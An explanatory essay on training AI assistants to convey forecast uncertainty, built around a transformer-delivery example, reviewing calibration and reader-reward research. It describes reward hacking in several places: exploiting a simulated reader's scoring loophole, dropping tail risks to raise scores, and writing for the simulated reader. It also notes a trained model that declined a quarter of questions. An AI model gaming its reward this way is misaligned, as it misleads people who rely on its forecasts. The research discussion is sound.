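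The goal of keeping people's expectations close to the forecast applies less well to an AI assistant. A central bank has this goal partly because expectations affect inflation, and in the experiment its forecast was also the best available. An assistant's forecast may be poor, and every model in *QuantSightBench* gave intervals that were too narrow. If an assistant's ranges miss more often than stated, a manager is right to trust them less, and a display that prevented those doubts would do harm.

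## How can an assistant be trained to convey a distribution?

A trainer could show the assistant's forecast to a reader, ask the reader questions the assistant hadn't seen when it wrote the forecast, and reward the assistant when the reader answers well. An assistant that wrote only "about 19 weeks" would then lose reward whenever the reader had to guess the chance of waiting more than 40 weeks. A rater who judges the forecast by how convincing it sounds gives the assistant no reason to describe the tail.

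### A reward that depends on the reader

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) built a training method on this idea. They imagine someone who asks an AI for a paragraph on a subject and later has to answer a related question. For example, a doctor might read an AI's note about a patient and then have to judge which of two conditions the patient has.

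A model is linguistically calibrated for a given reader if the forecasts that reader makes after reading its text are calibrated. The definition doesn't require any particular wording, so the model may write "60%", "probably" or a list of rival possibilities.

The reward for a paragraph z is

R = log f(x, z)_y

where x is the later question, y is its correct answer, and f(x, z)_y is the probability that the reader gives to y after reading z. A reader who gives the correct answer 60% earns the model −0.51, and one who gives it 5% earns −3.0. The logarithmic score is proper, so the model does best on average by leading the reader to the true probabilities.

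Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, on trivia questions. The model rarely stated its confidence, so they first had to teach it to do so. Llama wrote eight paragraphs on each of 10,000 topics, and a larger model, Claude 2, merged each set of eight into one summary, stating more confidence in claims that appeared more often. If six of the eight paragraphs named the same author, the summary might give that author a 75% chance. They then trained Llama to write such summaries directly.

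The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Each response must be read before it can be rewarded, and using people or a large model every time would cost too much. The researchers therefore trained two smaller models to imitate how Claude read the paragraphs. One lists every answer the paragraph gives to the question, and the other gives each answer a probability.

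This substitute reader has a loophole. It judges the answers one at a time, so their probabilities needn't add up to 100%, and a paragraph that led it to give every candidate 100% would earn a perfect score. Band and colleagues closed the loophole with a penalty:

reward = log f(x, z)_y − 5 × |1 − Σ f(x, z)| + 5 − 0.1 × log(π(z) / π₀(z))

The sum runs over all the listed answers, so giving two rival answers 100% each loses 5 points. Any weight above 1 makes the score proper again. In the last term, π(z) is the probability that the current model writes the paragraph, and π₀(z) is the probability that the model would have written it before reinforcement learning. This term discourages strange text that only the substitute reader would reward. The researchers also found that adding a constant of 5 reduced reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task.

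### How well it worked

The table gives accuracy, followed by calibration error in percentage points. To calculate calibration error, the researchers grouped answers by the reader's confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Claude split each biography into separate claims and checked them against Wikipedia.

| Test | Trained for accuracy only | Trained on summaries | Summaries, then reader reward |
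|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, simulated reader | 63%, 37 | 61%, 17 | 65%, 11 |
| Trivia, human readers | 60%, 40 | 57%, 16 | 60%, 12 |
| School and college science, simulated reader | 56%, 44 | 55%, 31 | 57%, 21 |
| Biomedical questions, simulated reader | 38%, 62 | 39%, 39 | 39%, 34 |
| Biographies, claim by claim | 40%, 60 | 44%, 30 | 47%, 27 |

The model trained for accuracy is a weak baseline. It didn't state any confidence, so the simulated evaluation treated it as 100% sure of every answer, and its calibration error is the share of answers it got wrong. Adding "I'm 63% sure" to every paragraph would have reduced this error to almost nothing on trivia without telling anyone which answers to doubt. Band and colleagues checked that their own model didn't do this. Its confidence varied widely and roughly matched its accuracy at each level.

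Compared with the model trained only on summaries, which is a fairer baseline, the reader reward lowered the error on trivia from 17 points to 11 with the simulated reader and from 16 to 12 with people, though the margins of error for people overlap slightly. The researchers also tried writing eight paragraphs for every question and having Claude summarise them on the spot. The error was 11 points on trivia, about the same as with the reader reward, but 30 points on science, compared with 21 for the reader reward. The reward therefore helped most on subjects outside the training data.

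Prompting alone worked surprisingly well for GPT-4, a stronger model. Asking it to state probabilities lowered its error on trivia only from 22 points to 21, but showing it eight sample summaries lowered the error to 12. It therefore makes sense to check whether training a current assistant with a reader reward works better than putting a few good examples in the prompt.

### What the trivia tests leave open

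The human test was easier than forecasting. Band and colleagues told people to take each paragraph literally and ignore what they already knew. They also gave people the correct answer, and asked them only how much confidence the paragraph gave to its main answer and whether that answer was right. A manager reading about the transformer doesn't have the correct answer and may know things the assistant doesn't.

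The simulated reader also differed from people. People's estimates of a paragraph's confidence had a correlation of 0.63 with Claude's, compared with 0.89 between one person and another. Even the 0.63 overstates the agreement, because the researchers had dropped five of their 15 annotators after their agreement with Claude fell sharply. Most of the paragraphs stated percentages, which are easy to read. A person and a model could much more easily infer different distributions from a range such as "11 to 37 weeks".

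The model could also guess the questions from its instructions. In one case, it had to write about the classic book in which a boy hides in an apple barrel, and the later question was what the book is called. But a manager who asks how long a transformer will take gives no hint that the insurer will want to know about week 52.

Finally, each trivia question had one correct answer, and the calibration error covers only the probability of the reader's top answer. By the reasoning behind decision calibration, getting that probability right protects someone who must accept the top answer or decline to answer, but not someone whose decision depends on the fourth most likely outcome.

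### Scoring questions about the transformer

The same reward could train an assistant to convey a forecast distribution, though this is a proposal that Band and colleagues did not test. It would work as follows:

1. The assistant saves its forecast distribution and writes a message.
2. A question writer who hasn't seen the message picks thresholds, extreme outcomes and conditions.
3. A reader sees the message and one question, and gives a probability.
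4. Once the outcome is known, the trainer rewards the assistant with the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to it.

The question writer must not see the message, because if the questions reused its numbers, a message such as "an 80% chance of 11 to 37 weeks" would always get full marks.

The next table applies this scoring to a reader who sees only that interval, imagines a normal curve and assumes that a strike makes no difference. Log loss is the reward with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The last column shows how many orders with known outcomes a trainer would need for the average difference in loss to reach twice its standard error.

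| Question | Correct answer | Reader's answer | Expected loss, correct answer | Expected loss, reader | Orders needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 26 weeks? | 26% | 42% | 0.575 | 0.629 | 130 |
| More than 40 weeks? | 7.8% | 5.7% | 0.275 | 0.278 | 2,300 |
| More than 52 weeks? | 2.3% | 0.3% | 0.108 | 0.133 | 550 |
| More than 40 weeks, if there is a strike? | 36% | 5.7% | 0.655 | 1.076 | 130 (26 with a strike) |

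The reader's answer about week 52 is wrong by a factor of seven, but this worsens the score by only 0.025 on average. In nearly 98% of orders, the wait is shorter than 52 weeks, and the reader who said 0.3% scores slightly better than one who gave the correct answer. In the remaining 2%, the mistake worsens the score by about 2 points. Over hundreds of training orders, an assistant could therefore learn that leaving out the tail improves its score.

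Other scores penalize errors in the tail even less. The mistake about week 52 worsens the Brier score by about 0.0004, compared with 0.025 for the mistake about week 26. The continuous ranked probability score is even less sensitive to the tail. If the assistant conveyed the whole distribution correctly except for treating 52 weeks as the maximum, its expected score would worsen by about 0.002 weeks, or 20 minutes. An assistant rewarded in this way has almost no reason to mention that the factory might wait more than a year.

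The trainer can score a conditional question only when its condition occurs, which for a strike is in a fifth of orders. Discarding the other orders doesn't distort the incentive, because the correct conditional probability still gives the best expected score. It also takes few orders to detect the mistake in the table, because the reader's answer is so far off. But a cause that arises in one order in 100 would need 20 times as many orders as a strike to produce the same number of scored questions. The trainer can't use any record of outcomes to directly score a question about preventing a strike, because nobody sees how the same order would have gone otherwise.

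### Getting more out of rare events

The simplest remedy is to ask about tails more often. The score remains proper as long as the question writer chooses questions without seeing the outcomes. The extra questions give mistakes about the tail more weight in the score, but they don't add evidence about the tail, because one late transformer is a single observation however many questions the trainer asks about it.

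Collecting extra examples of only the very late orders would make the assistant overestimate how often they happen. If the trainer included ten times as many waits over 52 weeks but no more of the shorter ones, the assistant would learn to put the chance of such a wait at about 19% instead of 2.3%.

Unfinished orders are a better source. If a transformer hasn't arrived after 45 weeks, its total wait is unknown but longer than 45 weeks. A trainer who leaves out such orders loses mostly slow ones. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to learn from partial information like this. The method rewards a model for the total probability it gives to all the values that could still be correct.

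It works because language models write numbers digit by digit. Suppose a model writes the wait in completed weeks, as two digits. To find the chance of 52 weeks or more, the program adds two probabilities:

P(first digit is 6 or more) + P(first digit is 5) × P(second digit is 2 or more, given the 5)

For the transformer, that is 0.9% + 1.92% × 71%, or about 2.3%. The program can do the same calculation for any threshold, without drawing thousands of samples. Yan and colleagues improved forecasts of how long computer programs take to run, and of molecular measurements where about a third of the results were only upper or lower limits. The method assumes that the gaps in the data don't depend on the missing values, so it would bias the model if customers cancelled the orders they expected to take longest.

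Yan and colleagues train the distribution inside the model, however, and not a message about it. To train the message, the trainer can avoid waiting for outcomes altogether by scoring the reader against a known distribution p:

expected reward = Σ p(y) × log f(x, z)_y

Every message that leaves out the tail then loses the full 0.025 on the question about week 52, instead of losing 2 points once in 44 orders. The assistant's own saved distribution can serve as p, which would teach the assistant to describe its forecast faithfully, whether or not the forecast is good. The trainer should keep the forecast fixed while training the message. Otherwise, the assistant could raise its score by saving distributions that are easy to describe.

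A simulated world can also supply p. The trainer could invent thousands of ports, suppliers and disputes, give the assistant some evidence about each, and calculate the correct answer to any question, including what would happen if somebody prevented a strike. But the designer decides how often disasters happen and what causes them, and the assistant might learn to expect the same in real ports. Simulated worlds are therefore safer for teaching it to write messages than for teaching it to forecast.

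A reader who treats 37 weeks as the limit gives a wait of more than 52 weeks no chance, so the log loss is infinite if such a wait happens. For this reason, Band and colleagues didn't use log loss in their tests, and in training they raised any probability below 0.01% to that level. The reader's expected loss on the question would be about 0.21 with that floor and 0.16 with a floor of 0.1%, so the trainer's choice of floor partly determines how much the assistant gains by correcting that reader.

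### Teaching a model to state its own uncertainty

Most later methods leave out the reader and reward the model for the probabilities it states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and its confidence q, and used this reward:

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining several passages, after removing some of the passages. With a reward for correctness alone, the calibration error was 37 points. With the new reward it was 3, and accuracy barely changed (62% instead of 63%). On unfamiliar tasks the error was 21 points, compared with 46 for correctness alone and 40 for the model before either kind of training.

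Damani and colleagues note that the logarithmic score wouldn't work in this formula. If a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, its expected reward would be 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could get zero by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. A reader reward avoids this problem because someone else supplies the questions, so the model can't choose an easier claim to be scored on.

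*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives similar rewards from the needs of users who act on an answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold. It averages the reward over different thresholds. If all thresholds are equally common, the result is similar to the Brier score. A trainer who cared about rare disasters could give more weight to users who act on chances of 1% or 2%.

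One confidence score conveys much less than a distribution. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers with a confidence for each. On medical diagnoses, the calibration error for the whole set of answers was 2 points, compared with 13 for a model trained to give three answers without a reward for calibration. The model trained with the reward also found more of the plausible diagnoses than a model trained to give one answer and sampled three times, and it used less than half as much text. But its first answer was correct less often, at 43% compared with 55%.

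The method failed on questions with missing evidence, where the model tended to give its three answers a total confidence of 100% although the correct answer was among them less than 30% of the time. An assistant forecasting the transformer could make the same mistake by dividing all the probability between "no strike" and "a short strike", leaving none for a fire at the supplier's factory. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives the model a "None of the above" option for the probability that every listed answer is wrong, and penalises lists that aren't valid distributions. A message about a forecast could likewise include "something else", with its own probability.

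*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) argues that rewarding stated confidence teaches a model to report well without changing its underlying uncertainty. Its method instead rewards agreement between a model's repeated answers when they are correct and disagreement when they are wrong. For an assistant that answers from a saved distribution, good reporting may be enough if that distribution is good.

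### Rewarding a set of numbers

A wait in weeks needs a reward that takes distance into account, since 20 weeks is closer to 19 than 50 is. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, had a model make 12 guesses at the same quantity and scored them as a set, using the continuous ranked probability score. The reward for K guesses p₁ to p_K is

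R = −(1/K) Σ |p_k − y| + (1/2K²) Σ Σ |p_k − p_l|

The first term rewards guesses close to the outcome y, and the second rewards guesses that differ from each other. Each guess then receives credit for how much worse the set would score without it.

Suppose the outcome is 5 and the guesses are 3, 4 and 8. The new reward gives the 8 and the 4 about 0.36 each and the 3 only 0.11, because the 8 is the only guess above the outcome and the 3 adds little to the 4. A reward based on squared error would penalize the 8 most and so push all the guesses together. Park and colleagues report that the new reward gives better calibration and smaller errors than rewarding each guess separately. For predictions of program running times, the rank correlation with actual times was 0.66, compared with 0.61 under ordinary training on correct answers.

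Twelve guesses are too few to represent the tail. Even if a model's guesses followed the transformer forecast perfectly, about three quarters of sets of twelve wouldn't include a wait of more than 52 weeks. Park and colleagues also tried a simulated task in which they knew the true distribution, a mixture of two normal curves. But their main scores for that task were based on the average of the guesses, so they don't measure how well the model learned the extremes.

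Rewarding an assistant for a single-number forecast doesn't teach it to convey a distribution. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) reports that untrained and leading models typically predicted price moves only 14% to 44% as large as the real ones. These small predictions aren't necessarily errors or signs of overconfidence. If a share is about equally likely to rise or fall by 5%, the best point forecast under squared error is close to zero. Only a forecast of the spread would show whether the models expected large moves.

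### Learning from real events

The reader reward needs many questions with reliable answers, which researchers now generate from the news. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) creates forecasting questions from daily articles, including some without a fixed list of answers. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) uses a language model to write questions that readers of about 800 news and data sources would naturally ask, each with an answer due in three to seven days. For reinforcement learning, the researchers generated the questions before training and scored them once the answers were known, so the model couldn't have memorised the outcomes.

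Asking what a reader would naturally want to know is a good way to produce unanticipated questions, but those questions may rarely be about disasters. This data is also unsuitable for learning about year-long delays because its deadlines are short.

Training on such questions improves forecasts. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a model learned to search the web and forecast more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with the Brier score as its reward. Its calibration improved by 30% to 40%. Its average score was about the same as that of the much larger Claude Opus 4.5 (0.254 and 0.256, where lower is better), at roughly 5% of the cost. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses the logarithmic score instead, but keeps every probability between 0.1% and 99.9%. A model limited in this way can state 2.3%, but it can't distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

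The answer format can also discard the distribution. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a model trained on 52,183 news questions that gives one answer and its confidence. The researchers then divide the remaining probability equally among the other outcomes. If the transformer question offered four ranges and the model gave 74% to the first, up to 26 weeks, the other three would get about 9% each. The correct figures are 18% for 26 to 40 weeks, 6% for 40 to 52 and 2% for more than 52. A factory that used the 9% to plan for a delay of more than a year would overestimate that risk about fourfold.

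### When the reader is easier to please than a person

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) also trained a model with a simulated reader, called a listener. The listener accepts or rejects an answer to a trivia question without seeing the answer itself, so it has to judge by the tone and detail of the rest of the text. The best outcomes are accepting a correct answer and rejecting a wrong one. Rejecting a correct answer ranks lower, and accepting a wrong answer ranks last.

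The training also helped when people judged the answers. Five annotators, judging answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves, accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one. They accepted about as many correct answers from each (31 and 30). This is encouraging, though the test covered fewer than 80 answers from each model. An accept-or-reject reward also suits only one kind of decision. It can teach an assistant to sound doubtful when it is probably wrong, but it doesn't help a reader distinguish a 2% chance from an 8% chance.

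The trained model also declined to answer 25% of the simulated test questions, compared with under 1% before training. On another test, its answers became more truthful but less informative. Some of its confident answers became rude, including one that ended with "Duh". Training did not discourage rudeness because the listener never penalized it.

Rewarding an assistant for how well a simulated reader understands its forecasts could teach it to write messages that don't work for people. A language model can extract probabilities from a list of 50 quantiles, so the assistant might learn to write such a list for every question. If the simulated reader always fits a normal curve, the assistant might state a false interval that gives the correct tail probabilities under that curve. The message would earn a high reward but mislead anyone who imagined a different shape. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*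 argues that most research on language models overlooks how people communicate uncertainty and the biases that affect them. Training with a simulated reader that makes no human mistakes would overlook them too.

A trainer could use a panel of simulated readers who make known mistakes. One would assume a normal curve, another would reason by proportion, and a third would treat the ends of a range as limits. To give all of them roughly correct answers, a message would have to state the tail explicitly. The panel would still contain only mistakes that researchers had already found, so the trainer would need new human readers from time to time. Band and colleagues took a more limited precaution of this kind by using the small substitute reader for training but choosing the final version with the help of the larger one.

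Without a limit on message length, the assistant has no reason to leave anything out, because a perfect reader is never worse off with more information. But a limit can lead the assistant to say too little. *LoVeC* (2025), which trains models to attach a confidence score to each statement in a long text, adds a reward for informativeness so that the model doesn't just write less. Band and colleagues noticed a related effect in their biographies, where their model wrote more claims that were correct but less precise, which helped its accuracy.

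If the trainer penalized every word, the tail would be one of the first things the assistant left out. Suppose one question in 20 is about waits of more than 52 weeks. The sentence "There is a 2.3% chance of more than 52 weeks" has ten words and improves the score of a reader given the interval by 0.025 on each such question, or about 0.00125 averaged over all questions. Any penalty above 0.000125 per word would therefore make the assistant drop the sentence. The trainer should instead set a word limit and weight questions by how much a wrong answer could cost the manager, though somebody would still have to decide what a year without a transformer might cost.

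### A test with hidden questions

A fair test would use several hundred forecasts whose distributions the researchers know, on subjects that weren't in the assistant's training. Some distributions should be skewed, some should have two peaks, and all should depend on at least one cause. Before the assistant starts, people who haven't seen the training questions would write the test questions. The researchers would keep these sealed until the assistant had written one message about each forecast.

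The readers should be people, with no answer sheet and no instruction to ignore what they know. A proper scoring rule should determine their pay. The researchers should score three kinds of question separately, because otherwise a small improvement in the middle could hide a failure in the tail:

| Score | Example for the transformer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | More than 22 weeks? | 37% |
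| Tails | More than 60 weeks? | 0.9% |
| Conditions | More than 52 weeks, if it hasn't come after 40? | 29% |
| Conditions | Was there a strike, if it took more than 40? | 93% |

Since the researchers know the distributions, they can score each answer by its expected loss without waiting for rare events. They should decide in advance what minimum probability to substitute for an answer of 0%, and report how many readers answered 0%. For questions about the tails, they could also report the share of readers who came within a factor of two of the correct answer. If each reader answered one such question, about 160 readers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 30% to 45%.

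An evaluation should compare the trained assistant mainly with a fixed template of the same length, filled in from the same saved distribution. The template might give the median, an 80% interval, two tail probabilities and the effect of the most important cause. The evaluation should also include the same assistant without the training, but with a few good examples in its prompt. A group that sees no message would show how well people score by guessing, and exact answers calculated from the distribution would give the best possible score. The evaluation should report how much of the gap between those two scores each kind of message closes.

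The researchers should also ask the simulated reader used in training the same questions. If its answers improve much more than people's do, the assistant has learned to write for the simulated reader.
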